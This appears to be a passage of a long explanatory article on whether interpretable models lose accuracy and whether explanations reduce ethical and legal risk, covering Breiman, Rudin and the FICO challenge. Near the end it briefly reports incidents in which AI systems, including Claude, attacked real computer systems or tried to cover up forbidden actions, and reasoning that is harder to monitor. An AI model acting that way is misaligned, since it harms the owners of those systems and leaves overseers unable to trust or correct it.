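# Predictive accuracy, interpretability and whether explanations reduce ethical and legal risk

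## What do interpretability, explanation and risk mean in machine learning?

In machine learning, a computer works out a rule from past examples, whereas in older software a programmer wrote the rule by hand. Lenders use such rules to decide who gets credit, hospitals to estimate who will fall ill, and American courts to estimate who is likely to be arrested again. For most of the field's history, researchers judged these rules by how well they predicted. Since the mid-2010s, regulators, courts and many researchers have also wanted people to be able to understand the rules, hoping this would prevent unfair decisions and legal trouble for the organisations that make them.

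The hope that explanations reduce ethical and legal risk is hard to test while its terms are loosely defined. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) complained that researchers kept calling their models interpretable without defining the term. The international standards bodies ISO/IEC (2025) acknowledged in a technical specification on the subject that the field still suffers from "a certain terminological inconsistency".

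### How developers train a model and score it

A model takes in facts about a case (its inputs, or features) and returns an output, such as a score or a yes or no. To train a lending model, a developer gathers old loans whose outcomes the lender already knows. A training algorithm then adjusts the numbers inside the model, its parameters, until the outputs closely match those outcomes. A close match proves little on its own, since a flexible enough model can memorise the old loans. So the developer sets some loans aside before training and tests the model on those. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, calls this split between training and test data the "one simple trick" that machine learning depends on. A common refinement is cross-validation. In the four-fold version, the developer cuts the data into four parts, trains on three, tests on the fourth, and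 repeats until each part has served once as the test. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) applied this version to 216 real datasets.

Predictive accuracy is how often, or how closely, a model's outputs match the true outcomes on data not used to train it. The simplest measure is the share of cases the model gets right, but a useless model can score well on it. If 5 in 100 borrowers default, a model that predicts repayment for everybody is right 95% of the time.

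The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) avoids that problem by measuring how well a model ranks cases. It is the chance that the model gives a higher risk to a random positive case (here, a borrower who defaulted) than to a random negative one. Suppose two borrowers defaulted, with predicted risks of 0.6 and 0.3, and three repaid, with risks of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. The model correctly ranks five of the six pairs of one defaulter and one repayer, and gets one wrong (0.3 against 0.5), so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The model that treats everyone alike scores 0.5, despite its 95% accuracy. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) recommends AUROC for medical models and advises against classification accuracy, which it calls improper at the thresholds doctors use.

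AUROC also does not measure calibration, the match between predicted and observed frequencies. Halving every predicted risk leaves the ranking and the AUROC unchanged, even though the probabilities are now badly wrong. *Perioperative risk scores*, a review of tools for surgical patients, notes that AUROC does not show how many true cases a model catches at any particular cut-off, which matters to a lender, who has to choose one.

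### Interpretable models and post-hoc explanations

An interpretable model is simple enough that people can read how it reaches each output. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) describes such models as constrained in form. For example, the developer might allow only a handful of inputs or require that predicted risk never fall as debts rise. The constraints that help vary by field, and Rudin doubts that a single definition of interpretability could cover every field.

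A black box is a model whose route from input to output people cannot follow, either because the calculation is too complex for anyone to take in or because the owner keeps it secret. ISO/IEC calls the first an "opaque box" and the second a "closed box". The difference matters because a secret model may be simple, in which case disclosing it would be enough for people to follow it, whereas publishing the millions of parameters in a large neural network would not help most readers understand how it works.

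The usual remedy for a black box is a post-hoc explanation, an account of the output that a separate procedure produces after training. This lets the developer keep the complex model and whatever accuracy comes with it. Rudin objects that if the explanation matched the black box everywhere, it could replace the black box. Since it doesn't, it must be wrong about the model in some cases, and the reader cannot tell which ones.

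The draft ISO/IEC specification (2025) counts both rationales and justifications as explanations. A rationale identifies what actually affected the decision, while a justification identifies something that would have been sufficient for the decision, whether or not it played any part. A person who has just lost a job or a loan will probably assume that any reasons given are a rationale.

### A worked example: the additive credit score

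Suppose a lender computes

score = 600 + 2 × (income in thousands − 40) − 30 × missed payments

and approves anyone who reaches 620. An applicant has an income of 45,000 and one missed payment. Income adds 2 × 5 = 10 points, the missed payment removes 30, and the score comes to 580. The lender refuses.

The terms of the sum are the reasons for the decision, so nobody needs a second procedure to find them. The applicant is 40 points short. A clean payment record would lift the score to 610, which still fails. To pass, the applicant would need an income of at least 65,000 with the missed payment on file, or 50,000 with a clean record. Explanations of black boxes are meant to recover the same two kinds of information: each input's share in the output (a feature attribution) and the changes that would have reversed the decision (a counterfactual explanation). SHAP is a popular attribution method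 that borrows Shapley values from game theory. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) note in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* that, for additive models like this one, SHAP recovers the model's own coefficients.

Even so, explaining the result in words requires choosing an income to compare the applicant's with. Their income added 10 points compared with the 40,000 in the formula, but lost them 10 compared with someone with a clean record who just passes on 50,000. A lender could therefore truthfully tell the applicant either "Your income was too low" or "Your income helped you".

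The formula is also a global explanation, which describes how the model treats everybody. The breakdown into +10 and −30 is a local explanation, which covers one decision. Here the two match, because a missed payment lowers every applicant's score by 30 points. They would differ if the lender subtracted 30 points for a first missed payment and 100 for a second. It would still be correct to tell this applicant that the missed payment lowered their score by 30 points, but anyone who took that for the general rule would be badly misled. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) warned that most methods then on offer would at best produce explanations that are reliable locally and misleading globally. Lipton gives an extreme case from image recognition, where a common technique highlights the pixels that most affect the output, but moving a single pixel may change the highlighted region greatly.

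### Three senses of transparency

"Readable" is itself ambiguous. Lipton separates three things that people mean when they call a model transparent.

The strictest is simulatability, which means that a person can take the inputs and the parameters and work through every step to the output in reasonable time. Someone with a pencil can do this for the credit score, but not for a formula of the same shape with 5,000 inputs. Lipton concludes that no family of models is interpretable by nature, and that an unwieldy list of rules or a deep decision tree could be less transparent than a compact neural network. Following one case from root to leaf of a tree may take only a few steps, even when the whole tree is far too big to grasp.

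Decomposability is a weaker requirement that each input, parameter and calculation have a meaning of its own. "Two points per thousand of income" meets it, but a weight on an anonymous input called "factor 17" does not. Lipton warns that even weights that look meaningful can depend on the choice of other inputs. In a model of flu risk, for example, the weight on vaccination can be positive or negative depending on whether the developer also included old age, infancy and weak immunity. Similarly, the lender's two points for income depend on the other inputs in its model and don't measure how income affects repayment in general.

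Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure. For linear models, training provably settles on a unique solution. Lipton found no comparable guarantee for deep neural networks. This kind of transparency helps an engineer who has to retrain the model every month, but it is of almost no use to the refused applicant.

Billa and colleagues still sort models this way, assigning each interpretable method in their comparison to the sense it mainly satisfies. Decision trees count as simulatable. Linear models count as decomposable, as do explainable boosting machines (EBMs). An EBM is a modern form of the generalized additive model (GAM), which adds up a separate curve for each input, so anyone can plot each input's effect. The credit score is a GAM whose curves are straight lines. The nearest-neighbour method, which bases its prediction on the most similar past cases, counts only as algorithmically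 transparent. These labels apply to whole families of models, so even a decision tree with a thousand leaves counts as simulatable. To compare individual models, the researchers used structural proxies such as tree size, because they judged that many aspects of interpretability depend on subjective human judgement.

### Ethical risk and legal risk

Ethical risk is the chance that a system produces decisions about people that are wrong, unfair or impossible for them to contest. Legal risk is the chance that a court annuls the organisation's decision, a regulator fines the organisation, somebody wins damages from it, or its defence fails in court.

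Test scores do not measure ethical or legal risk. Lipton gives the example of a hiring algorithm, which should serve productivity, ethics and legality, although a developer can usually optimise only productivity directly. A high AUROC offers little assurance that a model does not discriminate by race. It also does not account for mistakes introduced after testing. COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to predict re-arrest, needs more than 130 factors, and Rudin reports that typing errors are common. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, the chance that a form with 130 entries contains at least one error is 1 − 0.99¹³⁰, or about 73%. Defendants who cannot see how their score was calculated will struggle to show that an error changed it.

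Ethical and legal risk often rise and fall together, since unfair decisions attract lawsuits, but one can change without the other. Günther and colleagues cite work showing that developers can build a model and its explanations jointly, so that the explanations always look "harmless". A lender that did this might lower its legal risk by satisfying a regulator who asks only whether applicants received reasons. The applicants would be no better off, and arguably worse off, because they would be acting on a false account. Lipton had the same worry about explanations that developers tune to placate people, and asked how anyone could prove an explanation correct and "not merely appeasing".

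An explanation can lower ethical risk while raising legal risk. Suppose a lender publishes its scoring formula, which deducts 20 points for living in certain postcodes. Applicants can now challenge the deduction and the lender may well drop it, so ethical risk falls. But everyone refused under the old formula now has evidence for a legal claim, so a cautious legal department might prefer to keep the formula secret.

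### From explanation to lower risk

The promise that explanations reduce risk rests on a chain of four links:

1. The explanation is true of the model. Researchers call this faithfulness.
2. The people who receive it understand it.
3. They act better because of it.
4. Harm or liability falls as a result.

Earlier writers proposed shorter chains. Langer, Oster and colleagues (2021), in *What Do We Want From Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)?*, observed that it is often unclear how explanation methods are supposed to give people what they want from them, and proposed a model of the steps between. *Explainability as a Requirement for Hardware* (2023) summarises the model as information leading to understanding, which helps to satisfy people's goals. The four-link version adds truth at the start and separates what people do from the results, because the chain can break at each of those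 points.

A post-hoc explanation can match a model's predictions but be wrong about how the model makes them. Rudin gives the example of models that predict re-arrest, most of which use age and criminal history but not race. Because both inputs correlate with race in the data, an explanation could reproduce most of such a model's outputs with a rule about race, even though the model doesn't use race.

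*Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) treats an explanation's accuracy as independent of whether people understand it. An explanation may describe the model accurately and still be unusable to the doctor or loan officer who reads it.

Understanding also does not guarantee better action. *Explanation Design in Strategic Learning* (2025) argues that faithful explanations can steer people into burdensome changes that do not help them. For example, if the credit applicant is correctly told that the missed payment lowered their score by 30 points, they might spend a year or two clearing their record, reapply with the same income and a score of 610, and be refused again.

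There is also a theoretical reason to measure this link directly. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, consider an ideal decision-maker who knows all the statistical relationships in the data and always picks the action with the highest expected payoff. Write R for that payoff, X for the facts of the case, Ŷ for the model's prediction and Z for the explanation. They prove that

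R(X, Ŷ, Z) = R(X, Ŷ).

The explanation adds nothing for the ideal decision-maker, who already has X and Ŷ, from which it was computed. Any benefit must therefore come from helping real people, since an explanation might bring out things in the data that they miss. The largest possible gain can still be calculated. In an example from Guo and colleagues, a doctor decides whether to order a biopsy, and perfect use of the patient's data would raise the expected payoff by about a quarter over deciding with no patient data. Experiments on doctors are needed to measure how much of that gain an explanation provides. The evidence so far is discouraging. Guo and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 370 studies of AI-assisted decisions, in which adding explanations did not significantly improve the decisions.

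The last link can fail even when people do what the explanation suggests. Lipton notes that borrowers can improve their debt ratio, one of the inputs to American credit scores, by asking for higher credit limits while spending as before. Their score goes up even though their ability to repay hasn't changed. If enough borrowers do this, the score predicts repayment less well, and the lender makes more bad loans.

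Evidence for one link is therefore not evidence for the next, and researchers have gathered very little about the links that involve people. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) searched a large database and found 18,254 papers on explainable AI. Only 253 mentioned some form of user testing in the title or abstract, and 128 of those, 0.7% of the total, had tested explanations on people. The search would miss studies that don't mention testing in the title or abstract, so the true share is probably higher, but even a tenfold undercount would put it at only 7%. Many of the tests were also weak. Some only asked participants whether they found the system explainable, yes or no, which records their impression but doesn't show whether they understood the model or would make better decisions with its help.

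## Why did machine learning put prediction first, and what brought interpretability back?

The statistician Leo Breiman made the best-known argument for judging models by how well they predict. He left academic probability theory for thirteen years of consulting, then joined the statistics department at Berkeley in 1980 and was bemused by what his new colleagues published. In *Statistical Modeling*, Breiman (2001) divided people who analyse data into two cultures and sided with the smaller one, which judged models by their predictions.

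### The two cultures

Breiman pictured nature as a box. Facts about a case, x, go in at one side and an outcome, y, comes out at the other. In what he called the data modelling culture, statisticians start by assuming what happens inside the box. A common assumption is

y = b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + b_M x_M + ε,

where ε is random noise. They estimate the coefficients from the data, check that the formula fits, and read conclusions about the world off the coefficients. People in the algorithmic modelling culture treat the inside of the box as unknown. They look for any function of x that predicts y well, and judge it on cases they held back. Breiman guessed that 98% of statisticians belonged to the data modelling culture and 2% to the algorithmic one, which had many more members in other fields.

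Breiman himself came to put prediction first through his consulting work. The US Environmental Protection Agency wanted to detect chlorine in compounds without paying a chemist to study each one's mass spectrum. Breiman had data on 30,000 compounds of known structure. He used 25,000 of them to build a decision tree from 1,500 possible yes-or-no questions, then tested it on the other 5,000. It was right 95% of the time, both for compounds with chlorine and for those without. When he described the method to a friend who was a prominent statistician, the friend first asked, "What's the model for the data?"

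Breiman objected that a data model's conclusions apply to nature only if its formula resembles nature. He described a study of sex discrimination in a university's salaries, which used a linear formula with gender and 25 measures of academic performance as inputs. The gender coefficient was significant at the usual 5% level, and people accepted this as strong evidence of discrimination. Few people asked whether salaries followed a linear formula at all. If they didn't, the coefficient could be poor evidence of discrimination even though it was easy to interpret.

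Statisticians normally defend such a formula with a goodness-of-fit test, which checks whether the data depart from it by more than chance would allow. Breiman thought these tests missed far too much. He once simulated data with seven inputs and made the true relationship less and less linear, and the standard tests did not reject the linear formula until the departure was extreme. He also cited theoretical work showing that a test has little power when it looks for misfit in many directions at once. Another check is to plot the leftover errors, but William Cleveland, one of the technique's founders, admitted at a Berkeley seminar in 1993 that it could not uncover misfit in more than four or five dimensions. Because a goodness-of-fit test only returns pass or fail, several models that contradict each other can all pass, and the test can't show which is better.

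Breiman's rule was therefore to judge a model by its accuracy on a test set, which measures how closely its predictions for new cases match the real outcomes.

### Trees, forests and the Occam dilemma

In the late 1970s Breiman built a decision tree to study delays in Colorado's criminal courts and showed it to the state's judges. One branch separated District N, which was slower than the others. Breiman didn't comment on it, but as he left he heard one judge tell another, "I knew those guys in District N were dragging their feet." Breiman gave decision trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction.

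A random forest consists of many trees, say 50 or 100, each grown with some randomness in which inputs it can use at each branching. Every tree votes, and the forest outputs the most popular answer. Breiman compared forests with single trees on ten data sets:

| Data set | Single tree, test error (%) | Forest, test error (%) | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 5.9 | 2.9 | 51% |
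| Ionosphere | 11.2 | 5.5 | 51% |
| Diabetes | 25.3 | 24.2 | 4% |
| Glass | 30.4 | 22.0 | 28% |
| Soybean | 8.6 | 5.7 | 34% |
| Letters | 12.4 | 3.4 | 73% |
| Satellite | 14.8 | 8.6 | 42% |
| Shuttle | 0.062 | 0.007 | 89% |
| DNA | 6.2 | 3.9 | 37% |
| Digits | 17.1 | 6.2 | 64% |

Replacing a readable decision tree with a random forest improves accuracy much more on some tasks than on others. The forest avoids about one in 23 of the tree's errors when predicting diabetes, and almost three in four when recognising letters.

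Breiman gave random forests an A+ for prediction and an F for interpretability, since nobody can follow the votes of 100 trees. He called the conflict between the two the Occam dilemma, because greater accuracy generally requires more complex methods, which are harder to interpret. He advised aiming for accuracy first and then trying to understand why the method predicts well.

He also had a way to find out which inputs the forest relied on. He shuffled the values of one input among the test cases, so that it no longer carried any information, and measured how much the forest's errors rose. He tried this on records of 155 hepatitis patients with 19 inputs each. Since 32 of the patients died, predicting survival for everyone is wrong 20.6% of the time. Logistic regression, a formula that doctors are used to reading, was wrong 17.4% of the time and the forest 12.3%. Judged by its coefficients,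 the regression depended mostly on inputs 7 and 11, but a regression on those two alone was wrong 22.9% of the time, worse than predicting survival for everyone. When he shuffled the inputs, 12 and 17 stood out, and a forest using either one alone was wrong only 14.3% of the time.

Breiman concluded that more accurate models also give more reliable information about the world. His evidence is weak, because the forest misclassified only about eight fewer of the 155 patients than the regression did. His figures also support a conclusion he didn't draw, that a black box can help find a model simple enough for any doctor to read. The forest had helped him find a logistic regression that used only input 12. It was wrong 15.7% of the time, less often than the regression on all 19 inputs.

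### Replies from Cox, Efron and Hoadley

In a reply printed with the paper, David Cox of Oxford accepted that a black box may be the better choice when the future closely resembles the data, as in short-term flood forecasting. But he pointed out that people often need predictions for conditions the data do not cover, such as the effect on American cancer rates of cutting the medical use of X-rays by 10%. A test set drawn from the old conditions is no guide to accuracy under the new ones. Kass (2021) made the same point two decades later in *The Two Cultures*. Cross-validation assumes that new cases are statistically equivalent to the test cases, an assumption Kass thought appropriate in many business settings and "staggeringly strange" in most scientific ones. A lender that expands into a new country would also need predictions for conditions its data do not cover.

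Bradley Efron of Stanford distrusted the comparisons. He wrote that new methods always look better than old ones, because it is easy to pick favourable examples or to put less effort into tuning the old method. He also thought prediction alone is only occasionally enough. The post office needs only a program that reads addresses correctly, but the doctor who analysed the hepatitis records also wanted to understand the disease.

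Bruce Hoadley agreed with Breiman about nearly everything else, but he gave the most damaging reply to the Occam dilemma. He worked at the credit-scoring company Fair, Isaac, whose engineers had ignored formal tests of fit since the 1960s and judged their scores on test samples. But clients insisted on formulas they could read, and the company sometimes had to wait for lawyers and regulators to approve a score. So the engineers built scorecards, a form of generalized additive model (GAM). They divided each characteristic of a borrower into ranges and gave each range a number of points. They also adjusted the points by hand where they knew the data were weak, and forced the score to fall as certain kinds of late payment increased.

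Hoadley's "Fat Scorecard" had 162 weights and used 27 characteristics, compared with about 15 in a typical scorecard. It was very poor by textbook standards because only one of the weights was statistically significant. On the test sample, it slightly outperformed a neural network with 2,000 connection weights that a colleague had developed from the same data. It also beat a smaller, more traditional scorecard on that sample and on others taken one, two and three years later. Hoadley gave no error rates and did not claim that the result would hold for other data. Few people could hold 162 weights in mind, but a borrower could still look up the points for each answer, which is impossible with the network.

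In his rejoinder, Breiman called Fair, Isaac's method an exception. He argued that accuracy has priority in credit rating, as in stock prediction, and that interpretability is "a secondary goal that can be finessed". He gave the example of a computer scientist whose group managed investments using large neural networks. The group fitted small trees to the networks' inputs and outputs and showed the trees to clients. "Keeps them happy!" the man said. The trees were an early example of the post-hoc explanations Lipton later worried about, which merely appease the people who receive them.

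### Explaining the world and predicting it

Part of this quarrel was about what statisticians mean by explaining. Shmueli (2010), in *To Explain or to Predict?*, distinguished explanatory modelling, which tests a theory about what causes what, from predictive modelling, which produces outputs for new cases by any formula that works. The distinction has mathematical consequences. A model's expected squared error on a new case is

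expected error = noise + bias² + variance.

A model's expected prediction error is the sum of noise, squared bias and variance. No model can remove the noise. Bias comes from using the wrong form of model, and variance comes from fitting it to a limited sample. A researcher who wants to explain tries to minimise bias, while one who wants to predict tries to minimise the total. Suppose the noise is 10, and the true formula has no bias but so many coefficients that its variance is 5. Its expected error is 15. A simpler formula with a squared bias of 1 and a variance of 2 has an expected error of 13, so it predicts better even though its form is wrong.

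Someone can therefore understand exactly how a predictive model works and still learn nothing reliable about causes. Shmueli also showed that Breiman's standard had spread little to other disciplines. Of 1,072 papers published in two leading information-systems journals between 1990 and 2006, only 52 were empirical papers with predictive claims, and only seven of those properly modelled or tested predictions.

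In *Causally Colored Reflections on Leo Breiman's "Statistical Modeling"*, Judea Pearl (2020), who developed much of the modern theory of causal inference, concluded that both of Breiman's two cultures describe data, one with interpretable models and the other with uninterpretable ones. Before rereading Breiman's paper, he had taken the two cultures to be the causal and the merely descriptive. Interpretable models at least have the potential for a causal reading, but nobody can work out the effect of a policy without experiments or assumptions about what experiments would show. Pearl thought Breiman had been right about prediction, as long as the researcher also has a causal model, which can supply the interpretation while an uninterpretable algorithm does the predicting. This suits a scientist studying a disease, but it does less for a refused borrower who wants to know what the algorithm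 did with their application.

### How benchmarks and deep learning entrenched the standard

By the time statisticians were having this argument, machine-learning researchers had already organised their field around test scores. In the late 1980s DARPA, the US defence department's research agency, adopted the Common Task Framework, in which competing teams work on the same concrete problem and compare scores. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) describes this as the groundwork for modern benchmarks. According to *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021), Fred Jelinek of IBM and Charles Wayne of DARPA were crucial in developing the framework for speech recognition and machine translation. The framework was a response to the accusation that researchers had favoured glamorous theory over performance. David Aha, a graduate student, then created the UCI repository of free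 data sets, which made the approach accessible to everyone else. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) traces decades of applied research to the habit of using such data sets as benchmarks. Breiman took most of his ten data sets from Aha's repository.

Benchmarks are valuable because a method can win on them even if experts dislike it. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025) recounts that mainstream researchers had widely regarded deep neural networks as computationally impractical and theoretically inelegant. Mainstream opinion shifted after December 2012, when researchers presented AlexNet, a network that had achieved a breakthrough error rate on ImageNet, a benchmark for labelling images. Andrew Gordon Wilson, interviewed for *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), recalled "a lot of stigma" around deep learning and thought that acceptance might have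 taken many more years without striking results on a benchmark everyone understood. If researchers had insisted on methods they could interpret, they might have rejected one of the most useful inventions in their field's history.

This focus on prediction led researchers to neglect other aims. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) reports Koch and Peterson's observation that established methods such as support vector machines and Bayesian networks faded rapidly after the deep learning boom of around 2014. They attribute this partly to narrow benchmarks, which suit methods that reliably improve with scale. When prestigious publications require record accuracy, the safest choice for researchers is to make small improvements to a proven method, because an interpretable model that only matches the record does not qualify.

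Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, recalls with some bitterness that papers in those years were full of tables showing tiny gains in accuracy. She says everyone knew the results were a bit suspect, because researchers reran experiments until they got what they wanted or prepared the data differently for rival methods. Efron had warned of much the same thing. From 2007 Rudin worked on predicting manhole fires and explosions in New York, using electrical records going back to the 1880s. None of the complex methods improved on logistic regression. The power engineers could also discuss the regression with her team, and their comments helped to find faults in the data.

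### The return of interpretability

Interpretability never vanished from research. The expert systems of the 1980s consisted of rules and logic that people could read, and a few researchers kept working on ways to explain individual classifications. In *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) trace explainable AI as an organised field to 2016, when DARPA launched a programme on the black-box problem. DARPA had earlier done much to establish benchmark scores. The European Union adopted the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in the same year, and Afroogh and colleagues describe it as enshrining a "right to explanation" for algorithmic decisions. Lawyers have disputed whether it grants such a right, but the possibility was enough to make explanations a compliance matter for companies.

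Neither development required anyone to give up their neural networks. The DARPA programme made users' trust its central objective and brought post-hoc methods into the mainstream. Two early favourites were LIME, which uses a simpler model to approximate a black box around a single case, and Grad-CAM, which highlights the regions of an image that contributed most to the output. Models that are interpretable from the start became, in Afroogh and colleagues' words, "somewhat of an afterthought". This approach followed Breiman's advice to put accuracy first and understanding afterwards. Trust is also an awkward goal because a false explanation can produce it just as well as a true one, as happened with the investment clients who trusted their small trees.

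In a 2019 journal article, Rudin objected to this direction. She urged developers to stop explaining black boxes used for high-stakes decisions and build interpretable models instead, and argued that this would not usually reduce accuracy.

Afroogh and colleagues, almost fifty researchers from universities and companies, are even more critical of the programme's legacy. They cite a review by Hoffman of 34 explanation systems published between 2019 and 2021, most of which offered shallow explanations. Systems that adapted to the user through interaction improved understanding the most but were used the least. The group now wants experts to certify AI systems by checking their outputs against established knowledge and real outcomes, which resembles Breiman's use of a test set. Their position paper argues for replacing the field, but its criticism doesn't cover interpretable models or the use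 of explanations for debugging.

### How far practice changed

Calling interpretability's return a "shift" overstates the change. Suh and colleagues found a large literature on explainable AI, but the number of papers does not show which models developers build. Researchers' incentives have changed little. *Position* (2026), which argues for valuing ideas over leaderboard gains, criticises the field for still often judging work by benchmark results or by formal guarantees in idealised settings.

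Interpretability needed less of a revival in credit scoring, where Fair, Isaac was building readable scores for commercial and legal reasons decades before DARPA's programme or the GDPR. This is probably because a bank's clients and regulators could refuse an unreadable score, whereas nobody could reject a leaderboard entry for being unreadable. If that is right, customers and authorities who can reject unreadable models will change practice more than a new explanation method will.

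The companies that build the largest models have their own branch of the subject, mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out how a network's internal parts produce its behaviour. This branch has recently moved away from understanding for its own sake. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that their team at Google DeepMind had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems that bear directly on making advanced AI safe. Nanda described the new approach in a talk the next day, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. It relies on proxy tasks, which are measurable stand-ins for the safety problems that matter, so interpretability researchers were adopting a version of the test-set rule for their own methods.

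Anthropic's interpretability team made a similar change. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explained on 3 December that the team had long aimed to understand neural networks fully by breaking them down into interpretable components, but had moved over the past year towards work likely to help with AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason was that reading a model's written reasoning may become a less dependable way to check it. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps, and OpenAI reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. A second reason was that investigators needed to find out what had caused a series of incidents in which AI systems, including Claude, attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions.

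These are strong practical reasons to look inside a model, and they have little to do with the GDPR. They also serve different people than the GDPR does. A tool that helps Anthropic's investigators catch a misbehaving model doesn't give a loan applicant the reasons the model turned them down.

Some researchers think it is too early to give up on full understanding. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay from the company Goodfire, Cammarata proposes as a working hypothesis that people can now understand most of the individual neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. When researchers first studied InceptionV1, an early image model, they could interpret almost none of the neurons in its last layer. With later improvements to the architecture, and no change in the model's size or training data, Cammarata finds that 99 to 100% of them are easy to interpret.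 Engineers had made those improvements to help deep networks learn better, but they also made the network easier to interpret, the opposite of what the Occam dilemma would predict. Even if the hypothesis holds, knowing what each neuron responds to is only a first step toward understanding how billions of them combine to produce a decision.

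## Is an interpretable model less accurate?

How much accuracy an interpretable model loses depends mostly on the data. Interpretable models often predict about as well as the best black boxes on noisy records about people, such as credit files and health surveys. They usually do worse on images and most language tasks. The evidence conflicts for tabular data in general, meaning tables with one row per case. Some comparisons show no consistent difference, but in one large benchmark the strongest black boxes make noticeably fewer errors.

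Part of Breiman's Occam dilemma is true by definition. Interpretable models are a subset of all models, so the best of them cannot be more accurate than the best model overall. But nobody can find that best overall model from a limited sample. Shmueli's formula shows how a simple model can be more accurate in practice, when its lower variance outweighs its higher bias. Rudin argues that for a very large class of problems, developers lose almost no accuracy by searching only among models that people can read.

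### Rudin's argument from noise

Rudin starts from another of Breiman's ideas, the Rashomon effect, in which many different models predict about equally well on the same data. Breiman used it to criticise the data modellers, whose tests could not distinguish between contradictory formulas. Rudin uses it to challenge Breiman's own Occam dilemma, arguing that if there are many good models, some of them are probably simple.

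Her argument begins with noise in the outcome. Two borrowers with identical files may behave differently, in which case no model can predict both correctly. Noise makes a model's error vary more from sample to sample, so complex models that fit the training data closely do worse on test data. Developers respond by using only simpler kinds of model. A larger share of the models in that smaller class look about equally good. Since simple functions can often approximate complicated ones, some even simpler models will also predict well.

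A short calculation shows why noise makes more models acceptable. Suppose chance flips the outcome in a share q of cases, so that even the best possible rule is wrong that often. Another model disagrees with the best rule on a share d of cases. Where they disagree, the best rule is wrong with probability q and the other model with probability 1 − q. The other model's extra error is therefore

extra error = d × (1 − 2q).

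Suppose a developer will accept a loss of one percentage point in accuracy. Without noise, an acceptable model can disagree with the best rule on at most 1% of cases. If noise flips 30% of outcomes, the model can disagree on 2.5% of cases, and if noise flips 45%, it can disagree on 10%. The noisier the outcomes, the more a simpler model can differ from the best rule and still be acceptable.

Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2022) gave the last step of the argument a mathematical form in *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models*. Take a class of complex models that includes some simple ones. The Rashomon set contains every model in the class whose error is within a chosen tolerance of the lowest. Measure the distance between two models by how much their outputs differ. The theorem needs two assumptions:

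1. Every complex model has a simple model within some distance δ of it.
2. The Rashomon set is large enough to contain a whole ball of radius δ, which means one model together with every other model in the class that lies within δ of it.

The proof uses the first assumption, by which there is a simple model within δ of the one at the centre of the ball. That simple model is inside the ball, so it belongs to the Rashomon set and is accurate enough. If the Rashomon set contains four non-overlapping balls, it contains at least four different simple models.

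The theorem doesn't show that a particular dataset meets either assumption, and noise makes a large Rashomon set likely but doesn't guarantee one. A model that is "simple" in the theorem's technical sense may also still be hard to understand. For example, a polynomial of degree 9 is simpler than one of degree 10, but few loan applicants could follow either.

A good simple model may also be hard to find. Breiman's tree-building program, CART, chose its branches by rules of thumb and never optimised the tree as a whole. Rudin thinks he mistook the program's weaknesses for the limits of decision trees. Newer algorithms can find small, accurate trees within minutes, even for large datasets. She makes a similar point about linear models, which force predicted risk to change by the same amount with every year of age. A GAM can let the risk of reoffending fall with age and then level off, and readers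 can still see the whole relationship on a single plot.

### Images and language

Rudin does not extend the argument to computer vision or language, where very large neural networks dominate. She regards these problems as noise-free because the correct label for a picture of a chair is always "chair". Without noise, there is no reason to expect a large Rashomon set. Her account also fits Breiman's comparison of single trees and forests, in which the forest was only slightly more accurate than the single tree at predicting diabetes but much more accurate at recognising letters.

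But noise cannot be the whole explanation. *Demystifying the Accuracy-Interpretability Trade-Off* (2025) compared black-box and interpretable models at inferring ratings from written reviews. These ratings are surely noisy, since two customers can write much the same review and give different numbers of stars. Even so, performance improved as interpretability decreased, with some exceptions. This is probably because the theorem's other assumption fails here, as a simple formula that adds up points for individual words will struggle with phrases like "not nearly as bad as I had feared".

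So whether an interpretable model is less accurate depends on the inputs as much as on the noise. Grote and Buchholz point out in *Shaking up the dogma* that Rudin's 2019 article took account of this by limiting its claim to structured data with naturally meaningful features. "Missed payments" is such a feature, unlike the brightness of one pixel.

Researchers can still build some interpretability into image models. Grote and Buchholz describe a neural network that classifies lesions in mammograms by comparing parts of each image with typical examples it has learned. It shows the doctor which areas matched, and its accuracy came close to the best available. They acknowledge that calling the model "interpretable" stretches the word. It is still a deep network, and doctors can follow it only because its comparisons resemble how they read images themselves.

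### The FICO challenge

The best-known demonstration of Rudin's claim came from a competition to explain black boxes. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO ran the Explainable Machine Learning Challenge with several academic partners. *Why Are We Using Black Box Models in AI When We Don't Need To?* (Rudin and Radin, 2019) describes the competition. Entrants received anonymous records of thousands of people who had applied for credit secured on their homes. They were supposed to train a black box to predict who would repay, then explain how it worked.

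Rudin's team found that the most accurate black boxes beat a suitable interpretable model by at most about one percentage point, so they submitted an interpretable model instead. FICO gave them a special award for it. Rudin says later experiments on newer FICO data again found no trade-off between accuracy and interpretability.

The result is striking because the organisers had not asked for it, but credit data suit interpretable models unusually well. FICO's specialists had spent decades working out which facts about a borrower matter, and one of the competition's inputs already summarised several risk markers. Much of the complicated work had therefore been done before any entrant trained a model.

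### Wider evidence for parity

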